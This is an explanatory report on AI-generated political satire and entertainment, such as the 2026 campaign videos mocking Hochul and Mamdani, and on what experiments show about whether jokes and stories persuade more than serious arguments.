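# AI-generated satire and entertainment as political persuasion

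## What counts as synthetic satire, and what would it mean for it to persuade?

Synthetic satire is political mockery made largely with generative AI (software that produces text, images, voices and video on request) and meant as a joke. Politicians, campaigns, governments and private supporters now publish it, along with flattering songs, memes and cartoon serials made with the same tools. Researchers have only begun to test whether any of this material changes political views, and whether it does so better than a plain argument.

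On 1 September 2026, Bruce Blakeman, the Republican nominee for governor of New York, posted a typical piece of synthetic satire, a 43-second AI-generated video in the style of an American prescription-drug advert. *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video* (Cole, 2026) describes likenesses of the sitting governor, Kathy Hochul, and the mayor of New York City, Zohran Mamdani, both Democrats, gardening together, riding bikes and vaguely conspiring to make the state unaffordable. In the text above the video, Blakeman wrote that the pair were offering "delusion pills" for the cost of living. He then dropped the joke, listed 48 utility rate rises, higher taxes and departing businesses, and promised to cut utility bills in half.

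So the post contains both a joke and an explicit argument, meaning a message that openly states a position and supports it with reasons or factual claims, accurate or not. If a voter thought worse of Hochul after seeing the post, that alone would not show whether the bicycles or the rate rises had changed the voter's opinion.

Scholars have never settled on a definition of satire, but a common account says it combines aggression, play, laughter and judgment. Parody is narrower. *Parody and Fair Use*, a law review article, treats it as a form of satire that mimics someone else's work or style. The Court of Justice of the European Union set a similar test in 2014, in a case about a Flemish nationalist politician's calendar. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, a parody must evoke an existing work while differing noticeably from it, and must express humour or mockery.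 Under that test, a parody can mock something other than the work it copies, as Blakeman did when he copied drug advertising to mock Hochul.

Entertainment is broader than either, and includes anything people choose for pleasure, such as a song that praises a candidate and mocks nobody. Synthetic media is broader still, and includes any text, sound or picture that someone makes or alters with AI, whether playful or serious. When reporters asked Blakeman about the videos, he called them satire ("They like satire"). He had a practical reason to, because New York exempts satire from its labelling rule for deceptive political media.

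Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI parody continues a centuries-old tradition. He thought its scale, speed and realism had changed. The realism is surprising, since such parodies are obviously fake.

### Obvious or hidden, flattering or hostile

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful classification in *Generative Propaganda*. They noticed that journalists and fact-checkers were using "deepfake" for almost any AI-made picture of a politician, including harmless ones, and they sorted the cases by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal promotes or disparages the person.

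| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional | Soft fake: a cloned voice of a candidate sings a song | Auth fake: a campaign dubs its own candidate's speech into other languages |
| Derogatory | Deep roast: two Indian opposition leaders, face-swapped into a Bollywood scene, lament their failures | Deepfake: someone alters a politician's speech to insert controversial statements |

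"Auth" is short for "authorised". This table uses "deepfake" more narrowly than usual. The word ordinarily means any realistic AI-made portrayal of a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say, whether it hurts or helps them. Makers sometimes disclose the use of AI with a label or watermark. Daepp and colleagues found that it is more often obvious from the picture itself, which looks cartoonish or too glossy to be real.

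Synthetic satire falls mostly in the deep-roast cell, while AI entertainment also includes soft fakes. Brumfiel (2026), in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, reports that candidates in the 2026 American midterms used AI to improve their own image and to make opponents look bad, which covers both rows of the table.

The table draws on 55 interviews with 72 people, totalling 64 hours. In Taiwan, the team spoke to 35 people around the January 2024 election, mostly fact-checkers, journalists, researchers and others whose work is to track manipulation. In India, they spoke to 37 people just after the 2024 general election, and this group also included people who make the content, such as influencers, political consultants, advertisers and founders of AI firms. Interviewees in both places had expected a wave of deceptive deepfakes, but most of what they saw was not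 of that kind.

The Indian creators said they kept their use of AI obvious because of the law and their reputations. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs a synthetic media company, stopped making content for a while after a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna became national news and the prime minister called for a ban. Jadoun later signed a public pledge of transparency and put a visible watermark on the company's work. Balram Vishwakarma, whose marketing business grew out of a popular Instagram page, said clients would stop calling if they heard of anything shady.

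The creators believed their images were no less persuasive when they were openly synthetic. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, deliberately made one flattering image "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was not real. He believed that people who follow the story the image tells "do not care whether the image is real", and that the message gets through anyway. Daepp and colleagues treat this belief as a finding and write that obviousness did not compromise persuasion.

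That goes further than their evidence. They interviewed creators in only one country and did not measure effects on audiences. Their interviewees sell political persuasion for a living and have a strong interest in believing it works. The researchers acknowledge that the interviewees were largely experts or elites, and they call for research on audiences. The interviews are good evidence of why creators label their work, since creators know their own motives, but they provide only a hypothesis about how the work affects viewers.

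The line between obvious and hidden is also less clear in practice. In May 2026 Blakeman's campaign posted a cartoon in the style of *South Park* in which Hochul and Mamdani face an angry town hall. The drawings were clearly not footage, but the voices were realistic AI copies. The cartoon Mamdani says in his copied voice that higher utility costs are "actually a good thing". According to City & State's *Hochul said what???* (2026), neither politician spoke the lines. The election lawyer Sarah Steiner told the magazine that an average viewer could reasonably take the sound for genuine recordings laid over animation.

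A viewer of that clip has to work out whether a machine made it and whether the people in it really said those words. The campaign added a "Made with AI" tag to the post after the magazine asked about it, which resolves only the first question. An AI-generated video can also use words that the person really said. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* describes an advert by Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Texas, in which a realistic AI double of the Democrat James Talarico delivers remarks that Talarico had mostly made, though some were reworded or taken out of context. Axios contrasts it with the cartoonish adverts for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, which worked more like memes.

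### Slopaganda and deception

Another term, "slopaganda", refers to content produced in bulk. Klincewicz, Alfano and Fard (2025) coined it in *Slopaganda* by combining "slop" and "propaganda", and define it as "unwanted AI-generated content that is spread in order to manipulate beliefs" for political ends.

This definition does not require falsehood. Klincewicz and colleagues reserve "disinformation" for material designed to deceive, and they point out that propaganda can also work by using true statements to steer attention. Their example is the news site Breitbart, which tagged some crime stories "Black Crime" but had no equivalent tag for white offenders. Even if every story under such a tag were accurate, a regular reader would still get a lopsided picture. This matters for satire because a joke often makes no claim that a fact-checker could rate true or false, as with "delusion pills."

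On their account, slopaganda differs from older propaganda in the scale, scope and speed of its production and in how it can be tailored to small groups. A single clip therefore does not qualify, however many people see it. They exclude the AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice that Elon Musk posted in 2024 because it relied on the size of Musk's following, not on mass production. By the same reasoning, Blakeman's drug advert is synthetic satire but not slopaganda, though a campaign that produced such videos daily and aimed them at different groups would come close.

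The word "unwanted" doesn't fit entertainment well. People seek out funny videos and share them with friends, which is a large part of their appeal to a campaign. Two of the three authors seem to have loosened the term since. In *Lego To Deepfakes*, Alfano and Klincewicz (2026) apply it to the Lego-style videos of the war between the United States and Iran, which many viewers chose to watch. The workable definition is AI-generated content, wanted or not, that somebody spreads in bulk to manipulate political beliefs.

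### What a change of mind could consist of

If Blakeman's video worked, it might have changed a viewer's attitude to an issue by turning them against the state's energy policy. It might have left their opinion on energy the same but lowered their rating of Hochul from 45 to 40 on a scale of 0 to 100. It might have affected what they did, such as a vote, a donation, a signature or a decision to stay at home. Or it might have changed none of their opinions but made utility bills come to mind more readily the next time the election came up. Political scientists call this last effect agenda-setting, and it is close to what Klincewicz and colleagues mean by steering attention.

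Persuasion can change attitudes without changing behaviour, or the reverse. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that research in other fields has found mismatched effects on the two, and that almost all studies of AI persuasion had measured only attitudes. Its experiments therefore had people talk with an AI, then asked whether they would sign a petition as well as how they felt about it. The experiments tested conversations rather than comedy, but the same caution applies to satire. A study showing that a clip lowers a politician's rating does not show that the clip loses the politician votes.

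Brennen thinks political adverts usually do not change voters' minds about candidates. If that holds for AI adverts, any benefit to a campaign would have to come from attention or turnout, and Brumfiel's report leaves open whether the 2026 adverts would get anyone to vote.

### Compared with what?

A persuasion experiment shows some people the message, shows others something else, and compares their answers. The meaning of the result depends on what the second group saw. Comparing satire with an unrelated message is the easiest test, and shows only whether the satire has any effect. Comparing it with serious news on the same subject shows whether the humor adds to the effect of the facts. Only a comparison with an argument for the same conclusion shows whether joking persuades better than arguing.

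Brugman, Burgers and Beukeboom (2025), in *More engagement equals more persuasion?*, randomly assigned 679 Americans to read a satirical article adapted from *The Onion* that mocked McDonald's for advertising healthier food, a straight news report on the same campaign, or a straight report on an Adidas campaign. Everyone then rated how much they trusted McDonald's. Readers of the satire distrusted the company more than readers of the straight McDonald's report did, but not significantly more than readers of the Adidas report. The pattern was the same in a repeat with 675 people in the Netherlands.

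Taken alone, the McDonald's comparison would imply that satire breeds distrust, while the Adidas comparison would imply that it has no effect. Brugman and colleagues suggest that the straight report, which relayed the company's good news without criticism, may have raised trust and so produced part of the gap. They recommend adding a serious article that criticises the company, which would show whether the satire was more persuasive than open criticism of McDonald's.

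Their result doesn't fit well with *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (Burgers and Brugman, 2022). That earlier synthesis of 70 satire experiments found similar persuasive effects whether satire was compared with regular news or with a message containing no relevant information. However, most of the experiments used only one of these comparisons, so the synthesis had to compare different studies with one another. It also found that people learned more from satire than from a message with no relevant information, but no more than from regular news. All of this research concerns satire that people wrote or performed, not satire made with AI.

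### How big is an effect?

Researchers report the size of an effect in three main ways. One is percentage points, which suit yes-or-no outcomes. If a policy has the support of 44 per cent of people who watched a clip and 41 per cent of people who did not, the effect is 3 percentage points, or a net change of 30 people in every 1,000 viewers.

Standard deviations are a useful unit for effects on rating scales because they let researchers compare scales of different lengths. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and researchers divide the change in the average by it. In the American study above, distrust of McDonald's on a 7-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.29. A message that raised average distrust by 0.26 of a point would have an effect of 0.26 ÷ 1.29, or about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by a common rule of thumb.

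A correlation measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. If 100 people watch a satirical clip and 100 do not, and 55 of the watchers but only 45 of the others distrust the governor, the correlation between watching and distrusting is 0.10. A correlation that looks tiny can therefore represent a gap of ten percentage points. For two groups of equal size, a difference of *d* standard deviations converts to a correlation of *r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4), so 0.2 standard deviations also comes out at about 0.10. Correlations need extra care when the supposed cause was not randomly assigned. If people who become absorbed in a political drama agree with it more, the drama may have persuaded them, or they may have enjoyed it because they already agreed.

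Klincewicz and colleagues argue that even tiny effects can swing an election when a message reaches enough people. An effect of one percentage point among two million viewers would shift 20,000 people, provided that it lasts until polling day and that the viewers include people who had not already made up their minds. But in an experiment with 1,000 people in each group, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two groups by about two percentage points, so an effect large enough to decide a close race can be too small for an ordinary experiment to detect.

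## How could a joke or a story change a mind without arguing?

A voter who reads that the governor's energy policy has raised bills can doubt the figures, blame something else, or remember that the writer works for the other party. Psychologists call raising such objections in one's head counterarguing. Researchers who study jokes and stories mostly try to explain why people object less when they are laughing or absorbed. Their experiments used material that people wrote, so applying their explanations to AI-made clips is an inference.

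The standard account of persuasion is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. People who care about an issue and have time to think weigh the arguments, and are persuaded more by good arguments than bad ones. Other people rely on shortcuts, such as whether they like the speaker. Someone engrossed in a drama does neither, because they are concentrating hard on what will happen to the characters.

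### Absorption in a story

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, used "transportation" to mean absorption in a story that takes up a reader's attention, emotion and imagery. They took the metaphor from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who loses touch with parts of home and comes back somewhat changed. Absorbed readers may be unwilling or unable to object. The story may also affect them much as first-hand experience would, or they may come to care about a character and adopt that character's views. If any of these explanations is right, readers who are more absorbed should end up with beliefs closer to what the story implies, even if the story never states it.

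To test this, Green and Brock wrote a 15-item questionnaire, scored from 15 to 105, on things like whether the reader's mind wandered and how easily they could picture the events. The main story, "Murder at the Mall", came from a best-selling non-fiction book. In its nine pages, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl called Katie to death in a shopping centre. They also wrote a dull version in which a clown makes Katie giggle by blowing bubbles. Readers of the murder story scored 74 on average and readers of the dull version 62, so the questionnaire did pick up differences between stories.

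In the first experiment, 97 students read the murder story, laid out either as a newspaper report or as magazine fiction. They then estimated how common stabbings are and said whether psychiatric patients should be free to go out unsupervised. Green and Brock compared the more absorbed half of the students with the less absorbed half. The more absorbed half thought violence was more common and rated Katie more warmly (48 against 43 on a 60-point scale). They also favoured restricting patients more, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Two further experiments, with 69 and 274 students, showed the same general pattern, and when Green and Brock combined all three, the difference was reliable on every belief measure.

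The label did not consistently affect absorption or beliefs, even when the third experiment presented the story as a doctor's dream. However, many students could not say afterwards whether the story was supposed to be true, so the comparison is weaker than it looks.

These three experiments measured absorption but did not manipulate it, so people who already thought the world was dangerous might have found the murder more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier. The earlier beliefs did not predict absorption, but absorption predicted how far views on psychiatric patients and justice had moved. This makes prior belief an unlikely explanation but leaves others, such as a suggestible temperament that makes people both easier to absorb and easier to persuade.

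The second experiment also tested whether more absorbed readers had fewer objections. Researchers usually ask people to list their thoughts, then sort them into those for and against the message, but readers of the murder story wrote things like "Horrifying", which is neither. So Green and Brock asked readers to circle anything in the story that rang false, a task the researchers named after Pinocchio. The more absorbed readers circled about 4 passages on average, and the less absorbed about 10.5. This fits the idea that absorption reduces doubt. But the students did the circling after reading, and the sample was too small to test whether having fewer doubts changed their beliefs.

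Only the fourth experiment changed absorption by random assignment. Students read "Two Were Left", a short tale of a starving boy and his dog, stranded on the ice, who refuse to kill each other and are rescued. Some read it normally. Others had to look for words too hard for a child of about ten, a task meant to disrupt their absorption. They reported less absorption than the normal readers (59 against 64) and agreed less with statements about loyalty and friendship that the story implies (4.65 against 4.86 on a 7-point scale, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation). The two groups together agreed with these statements more than students who had read an unrelated story or none, by about 0.4 standard deviations.

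This is the paper's best evidence that absorption causes belief change, but it has limits. The word-hunters also remembered the story slightly less well, and the gap in beliefs was no longer significant after Green and Brock adjusted for memory-test scores. The beliefs were about loyalty between friends, and few people hold such beliefs as firmly as a party allegiance. Students also reported them right after reading. None of the four experiments included an essay arguing for the same conclusion, so they cannot show that a story persuades better than an argument.

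Later work has revised the idea that absorbed readers are cut off from the real world. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, describe absorption as rising and falling, with the closest attention at suspenseful moments, and report that absorbed people also think more about their own lives. Memories that match the story reinforce its message, while memories that contradict it may make people more critical and interrupt their absorption. If so, a drama about a family that cannot pay its electricity bill should be most persuasive to viewers who have struggled to pay their own, many of whom may already blame the government.

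Green and Appel also define a narrative as having characters, events that unfold over time, and causal links between those events. This excludes a good deal of political content. A cartoon serial fits the definition, but a picture of a politician dressed as a clown has only a character, so if it persuades anyone, it probably does so in some other way.

### Characters and lowered resistance

In 2002, Slater and Rouner adapted the elaboration likelihood model to stories, calling their version the extended elaboration likelihood model. They wanted to explain entertainment-education, the practice of placing a social or political message inside a drama, song or show that people choose for pleasure. In the original model, how carefully people examine a message depends largely on how much the issue matters to them. Slater and Rouner argued that with a story it depends on their interest in the plot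 and characters, and that it is hard to follow a plot while arguing against it.

A story could therefore influence people who disagree with its message and would reject the same point in a speech. But the message has to come through the plot. If a character stops to lecture the audience, viewers notice that somebody wants to persuade them and their objections return. Campaign songs and cartoons are at a disadvantage because viewers can often see who made them and why.

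Moyer-Gusé extended this reasoning in 2008 by pointing out that people resist persuasion not only by objecting, but also by avoiding a message, resenting being told what to do, or assuming that a danger applies only to others. Different features of entertainment should weaken different forms of resistance. An enjoyable programme gives people less reason to avoid it, and a story makes the intent to persuade less obvious. Watching a misfortune happen to a likeable character can make viewers feel that it could happen to them.

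Much of this depends on identification, in which a viewer loses some self-awareness and temporarily takes on a character's perspective and goals. Green and Appel distinguish identification from transportation, although the two often occur together. For example, a viewer can be gripped by a thriller without taking any character's side. If identification changes minds, viewers' opinions should move towards those of the character they identify with, and retelling the same events from an opponent's point of view should move them the other way.

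Identification suits some political entertainment better than others. A flattering soft fake can present its subject as a person to root for. A deep roast invites the audience to laugh at the politician, and few people take on the perspective of someone they are laughing at. A roast could still use identification by showing sympathetic victims, such as the residents facing Hochul and Mamdani in the cartoon town hall.

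### The effort of getting the joke

Many researchers explain humour with incongruity theory, which a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* describes. A joke begins with one familiar way of understanding a situation, then brings in a second that does not fit. The listener has to reinterpret the opening in light of the ending.

Miczo and Zhao (2026), in *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, discuss a 2016 joke in which the American talk-show host Conan O'Brien said that Donald Trump had fallen to second place in a national poll but was still in first place among 1930s Germans. Listeners had to make the unstated comparison between Trump's appeal and Hitler's themselves to find the line funny, so they had already worked it out before they could object to it.

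Young proposed in 2008 that understanding a joke uses up mental capacity that listeners would otherwise spend on objections. This resource-allocation account implies that a joke that takes more effort should meet fewer objections, as long as people understand it, and that anything that frees up capacity, such as a second viewing, should bring the objections back. It also implies that listeners have little control over the effect, which the handbook chapter makes the main point of dispute. The alternative is that people choose to treat what they hear as a joke and so don't scrutinize it, in which case its influence lasts only as long as they keep making that choice.

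Droog and Burgers (2024), in *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news*, measured how hard people found it to think about the point of a satirical message. They wrote short transcripts in the voice of the satirical host Trevor Noah. One compared student debt to herpes, since almost everybody has it and it never goes away. Another told borrowers that they would still be repaying after a thousand years in heaven. In the first two experiments, readers reported little difficulty, averaging only about 2.1 to 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. People may misjudge their own mental effort, and a fast video gives them less time to think than a transcript, but a joke that everyone gets at once is unlikely to persuade through this mechanism.

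Humour can also persuade by making people like whoever is telling the joke. In the elaboration likelihood model, liking is one of the shortcuts people use when they are not weighing arguments. If liking explains the effect of satire, the same script should persuade less without the comedian's name on it. An anonymous AI clip has no comedian to like, though viewers may feel some warmth towards the account that posted it.

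### "Just a joke", now and a week later

The main reason to expect satire to fail is message discounting, in which people dismiss a message as "just a joke" that should not affect their judgement. In 2007, Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne tested this idea against accounts that predict satire can persuade. In their first study, 212 undergraduates read one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Students who found the material funnier tended to like Maher more, follow the text more closely and object less, all of which should help persuasion, but they were also more inclined to discount what they had read.

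Those were correlations, so the second study varied the humour itself. The researchers gave 204 undergraduates one of four versions of a message based on a routine by the comedian Chris Rock that criticised the profit motive in medical research. The versions differed in how funny they were and whether they carried Rock's name. Students thought about the funny and serious versions in similar depth, but discounted the funny ones more. Straight afterwards, the funny versions were no more persuasive than the serious ones. A week later, the funny versions showed a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time as people forget their reason for discounting it.

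On this account, people read a joke carefully but not critically, so they absorb its content with little resistance. They keep it from affecting their opinions while they remember that it came from a comedian, but once they forget the source, it can influence what they think.

In the strict sense, a joke has a sleeper effect only if its influence grows over time. Suppose a serious article immediately raises support for a policy by 6 percentage points and a joke raises it by 1. If both effects are 3 points a week later, the joke has a sleeper effect. If both are 1 point, the article's effect has faded and the joke's has not changed. The gap closes in both cases, so measuring only the gap would not distinguish them.

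The growth requires content that is persuasive in its own right. People must also set it aside at first, then forget why they did so while remembering the content. Pure mockery may not meet the last condition, because it is hard to remember Blakeman's "delusion pills" without remembering that they were a gag. An invented quotation is more likely to meet it. A viewer of the town-hall cartoon might forget the drawings and keep the impression that Mamdani called higher utility costs "actually a good thing". Miczo and Zhao similarly suggest that a listener could dismiss the punchline of the O'Brien joke and still learn the poll result.

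A single study with 204 students is weak evidence for such an important idea, and the result does not prove that forgetting the source was responsible. Recall was about 62 per cent in the humorous conditions and 39 per cent in the serious ones, so the comic version may have gained influence simply because students remembered more of it. The team also struggled to write fair serious versions for comparison. In one monologue, Maher proposed that the right to bear arms should cover only muskets, the weapons of the Founding Fathers' time. The proposal works as satire but looks ridiculous as a serious argument, and substituting better arguments would have changed the content as well as the tone.

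Researchers also disagree about whether discounting a message as a joke reduces objections to it. Nabi and colleagues reasoned that people don't bother to argue with something they regard as a joke. But Droog and Burgers cite work by Boukes and colleagues in which people who found satire funnier took it less seriously and were then more likely to argue with it. Even if jokes do reduce objections, that does not show that they persuade, because a viewer who sees no claim in a clip won't object to it or be persuaded by it.

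### Enjoyment, appreciation and indignation

Schneider and colleagues combined many of these ideas in 2021 in a model with two routes, which Brugman and colleagues explain and test. People who watch political entertainment for pleasure have little reason to reflect on it, but they are paying attention, so the message may influence them without their noticing. People who watch because they find the content meaningful, for example because it makes a hard subject clearer, think about it and may change their minds knowingly. Researchers call the first route hedonic and the second eudaimonic, but "enjoyment" and "appreciation" are plainer names for them.

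If the model is right, satire should persuade more when people enjoy it more and appreciate it more. Brugman and colleagues tested this in the two experiments on the *Onion*-style article about McDonald's, and neither prediction held. Readers enjoyed the satire more than the straight reports, but enjoyment went with less distrust of the company, so it hid part of the satire's effect. They appreciated the satire less, and this lower appreciation accounted for the rise in distrust.

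Amusement may have led readers to dismiss the criticism, which would be message discounting again. A good mood may also have made them judge everyone more kindly, including McDonald's. Brugman and colleagues asked about the company before asking about enjoyment and appreciation, to avoid revealing the study's purpose, but this order meant that readers' opinions of McDonald's could have influenced their answers about the article. The results count against the two-route model, at least for short written satire, but do not establish what happened instead.

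Laughter at a politician can also carry anger. *The Bitter Laughter* (D’Errico and Poggi, 2016) distinguishes surface parody, which exaggerates something the target really does, from deep parody, which moves the target into a different category of person. (Deep parody is unrelated to deepfakes.) The Italian comedian Maurizio Crozza used surface parody when he played Renato Brunetta, a very short politician, by standing on his knees. Another comedian, Max Paiella, used deep parody to play Fabrizio Cicchitto, a member of parliament devoted to Silvio Berlusconi. He wore a long white apron under his jacket and read out bills like a restaurant menu. To get the joke, viewers must see Cicchitto as a waiter and work out that Berlusconi decides what he serves.

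In D'Errico and Poggi's experiment, deep parody aroused more negative emotion than surface parody, especially indignation, which led to harsher judgements of the politician. The politician's gender also affected the result. On this account, satire works by making people angry about a moral failing, and a clip that is merely funny should have little effect. Image and video generators make it easy for any campaign to produce deep parody by showing a politician as a waiter, a king or a baby. But the waiter image would mean little to viewers who did not already suspect that the politician was servile.

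### How opposed routes cancel out

Reviews of satire experiments find small and inconsistent average effects. That could mean that none of these mechanisms matters much, or that several matter but work in opposite directions.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers randomly show people either a satirical clip or a serious one on the same subject. The satire raises absorption by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of absorption adds 0.2 standard deviations to attitude change. The satire also raises discounting by 0.4 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of discounting subtracts 0.25 standard deviations from attitude change.

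- Through absorption: 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.10
- Through discounting: 0.4 × (−0.25) = −0.10
- Total: 0.10 − 0.10 = 0

The experiment would find no difference between the clips because the two routes would cancel out. The total would also vary with the audience. Among viewers who took the satirist seriously, the clip might raise discounting by only 0.2, for a total of +0.05. Among viewers who found it tedious, absorption might rise by only 0.1, for a total of −0.08. If the discounting route lost half its strength over a week while the absorption route held steady, the original total of zero would rise to +0.05, a sleeper effect.

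An experiment would need more than 6,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, far more than any of the experiments above had. The sums are also right only if absorption causes attitude change at the stated rate. Researchers usually estimate that rate by comparing people who happened to be more or less absorbed, which has the same problem as Green and Brock's first three experiments.

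Droog and Burgers found a pattern of this kind across six experiments with 3,139 Americans, on climate change, student debt and Brexit. Compared with matched messages without a joke, the humorous ones gained agreement because people found them funnier and felt less angry. They lost agreement because people discounted them more and felt less worried. These opposing influences hid any overall effect on attitudes. Droog and Burgers had expected discounting to help persuasion by reducing objections, but it weakened persuasion. Worry matters because the messages warned about problems, and a reader cheered up by a joke may see less need to act on them.

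Anger reduced agreement in these experiments, whereas indignation made D'Errico and Poggi's parodies more effective. The findings are compatible if people were angry at different things. Anger at a politician should make a joke about that politician more effective, while irritation with the host or the message should make it less effective. A questionnaire that measures only how angry people feel cannot separate the two.

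### Observations that would tell the mechanisms apart

Most experiments on humour cannot show which mechanism changes people's opinions, because the steps between hearing the joke and forming the opinion were never measured. Miczo and Zhao reviewed 34 experiments on humour in the media. Four tested for an intermediate step, and another four tested whether such a step varied between people or situations. Only five measured whether the humour had put people in a good mood. The better approach is to change one thing at a time and see whether the persuasion changes with it.

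| If persuasion depends on... | Change this | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Interrupt the story without cutting any of it | Beliefs move less |
| Identification | Tell the same events from the opponent's side | Beliefs move towards the opponent |
| Mental effort | Let people watch again, or explain the joke | Objections return and persuasion falls |
| Liking for the source | Remove the comedian's name | Persuasion falls |
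| Indignation | Keep the joke but remove the moral failing | The target's rating recovers |

Discounting satire as just a joke should make it less persuasive, while being too occupied with the joke to object should make it more persuasive. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could add a line at the end of a clip in which the satirist says that the criticism is meant seriously. If people had been discounting the clip, the line should make it more persuasive. If the joke had used up their capacity to object, the line should make little difference, or make the clip less persuasive by giving them time to think.

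Testing for a sleeper effect requires measuring opinions on the day and again at least a week later, with a comparison group that saw nothing, to distinguish growth in the joke's effect from fading of the serious message's effect. Researchers would also have to ask people at the later date what they remember and where they think they heard it. If the effect grows only among people who recall the claim but have forgotten the joke, forgetting the source is the likely cause. If it grows just as much among people who still remember the comedian, the cause is probably how well the joke helped them remember the content.

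## Does satire persuade more than a serious message?

On average across experiments, satire persuades at most slightly more than a serious message. In *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion*, Burgers and Brugman pooled 70 experiments with 22,969 participants and found only limited evidence that satire persuades. Satire put people in a better mood than regular news did, but it also made them more likely to dismiss the message as a joke.

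The effect varied considerably around the average. Satire persuaded Republicans more than other voters, and students more than the general public. It was also more persuasive on television than online or in print, and when it mocked people or organisations rather than an issue.

Some of these findings favour AI-made satire. A deep roast always targets a person, and video generators can reproduce some of the faces, voices and timing of television. But the published experiments probably overstate satire's effect on an electorate, because they often rely on students, who are the easiest participants for a university to recruit. The result for Republicans is harder to interpret. Most American television satirists lean left, so Republicans may have had further to move than Democrats who already agreed with the host. The pooled data can't confirm that, because experiments with different audiences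 usually use different jokes and topics too.

Research on humour in general gives firmer numbers. *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) combined 89 studies from various fields and found an average correlation of 0.13 between humour and persuasion. The correlation was 0.12 for attitudes, 0.09 for intentions and 0.23 for knowledge. If opinion splits evenly overall, a correlation of 0.12 means 56 people in 100 agree with the message after the funny version and 44 in 100 agree without it.

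A twelve-point swing in an election would be enormous and is unlikely. In most persuasion experiments, people have to pay attention to a message and answer questions right afterward, often on a subject they had hardly thought about. Voters see a clip among hundreds of other messages, and many have already made up their minds.

Walter and colleagues also found that persuasion rose with the intensity of the humour up to a point, then fell. If that holds for political clips, the one people share most because it is hilarious may not be the most persuasive.

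An effect of this size is easy to miss. A correlation of 0.12 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations, and an experiment needs roughly 270 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The experiments that Burgers and Brugman pooled averaged about 330 participants across all groups. *From Punchlines to Punches* (2023), a synthesis on light-hearted and acerbic political satire, covered 33 studies with 7,469 participants in total, or about 226 per study. Most experiments that small would fail to detect an effect even if satire worked as well as other humour, and those that did detect one would tend to overestimate it. So some of the contradictory results in this field are probably due to chance.

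According to Miczo and Zhao, most of the media experiments they reviewed compared one piece of funny content with one piece of unfunny content, without varying anything about the humour itself. If a comedian's routine persuades more than a news report in such a test, the cause may be the jokes, the comedian's delivery, or the fact that the routine attacks somebody and the report doesn't.

### The same message, with and without the joke

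The six experiments by Droog and Burgers come closest to isolating the effect of the joke. For each joking transcript in Trevor Noah's voice, they wrote a serious version in which he made the same complaint. For example, a joke about repaying loans after a thousand years in heaven became a statement that borrowers would be repaying well into middle age. Four of the experiments also had a version that credited the serious words to Lester Holt, a newsreader on the American network NBC.

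Readers then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the issue was a problem. In the first experiment on student debt, people who read a joke comparing debt to herpes averaged 68.1, and those who read the joke about heaven averaged 65.4. The average was 65.6 for Noah's earnest message and 64.5 for Holt's message. Differences this small could easily be chance. Across the first three experiments, the correlation between reading a joke and agreeing with the message was 0.03, and across the other three it was −0.01.

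These near-zero totals combine opposing effects of amusement and discounting. In the first three experiments, Droog and Burgers estimated that amusement raised agreement by 0.23 on a standardised scale, while discounting lowered it by 0.15. The jokes' other effects lowered it by another 0.06, which is within the range of chance, leaving a total of 0.02. The total is more trustworthy than its parts because the researchers assigned the jokes at random but could not assign amusement at random.

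These experiments may have underestimated how much satire persuades. They used written satire about issues, and in the pooled data satire persuades less when it is written and when it targets issues. The participants leaned liberal, and those asked about climate change rated it 81 out of 100 as a problem, which left little room for the jokes to raise their concern. The estimate is also imprecise. The plausible range for the first three experiments, −0.07 to 0.14, includes the 0.12 that Walter and colleagues found for humour and attitudes.

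The results suggest that a joke adds little to a serious complaint. But everyone in these experiments read some version of the message, so the results don't show whether the complaint itself changed anyone's mind.

Brugman and colleagues' experiments on an *Onion*-style article about McDonald's included a control group that read about Adidas instead. Participants were asked about the point the satire was making, whether McDonald's truly wants to help people make healthy choices. On this question too, American readers of the satire were far more sceptical than readers of the straight report but no more sceptical than the control group, so the satire probably had no effect. Americans already doubted the company's commitment, averaging 5.7 out of 7 for distrust across all the groups, which left little room for satire to increase their doubt.

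The results for general distrust of McDonald's were different. Among the Americans, the satire's estimated effect compared with the Adidas article was 0.22, too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate rose to 0.52 when Brugman and colleagues held enjoyment constant, so enjoyment had hidden more than half of the apparent effect. Dutch readers did not enjoy the satire more than the straight articles, so enjoyment did not hide any effect among them. The overall pattern of distrust was still much the same in both countries, which suggests that enjoyment was not the main reason for it.

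Boukes, Boomgaarden and colleagues, in *At Odds*, found a similar conflict with a different measure. Compared with older people, young adults became more absorbed in satirical items than in regular news. Absorption reduced objections to the satire, which lowered opinions of its target. But finding the item funny improved opinions of the target, especially among people who already agreed with the satirist. Making supporters laugh at an opponent could therefore work against a campaign that wants them angry.

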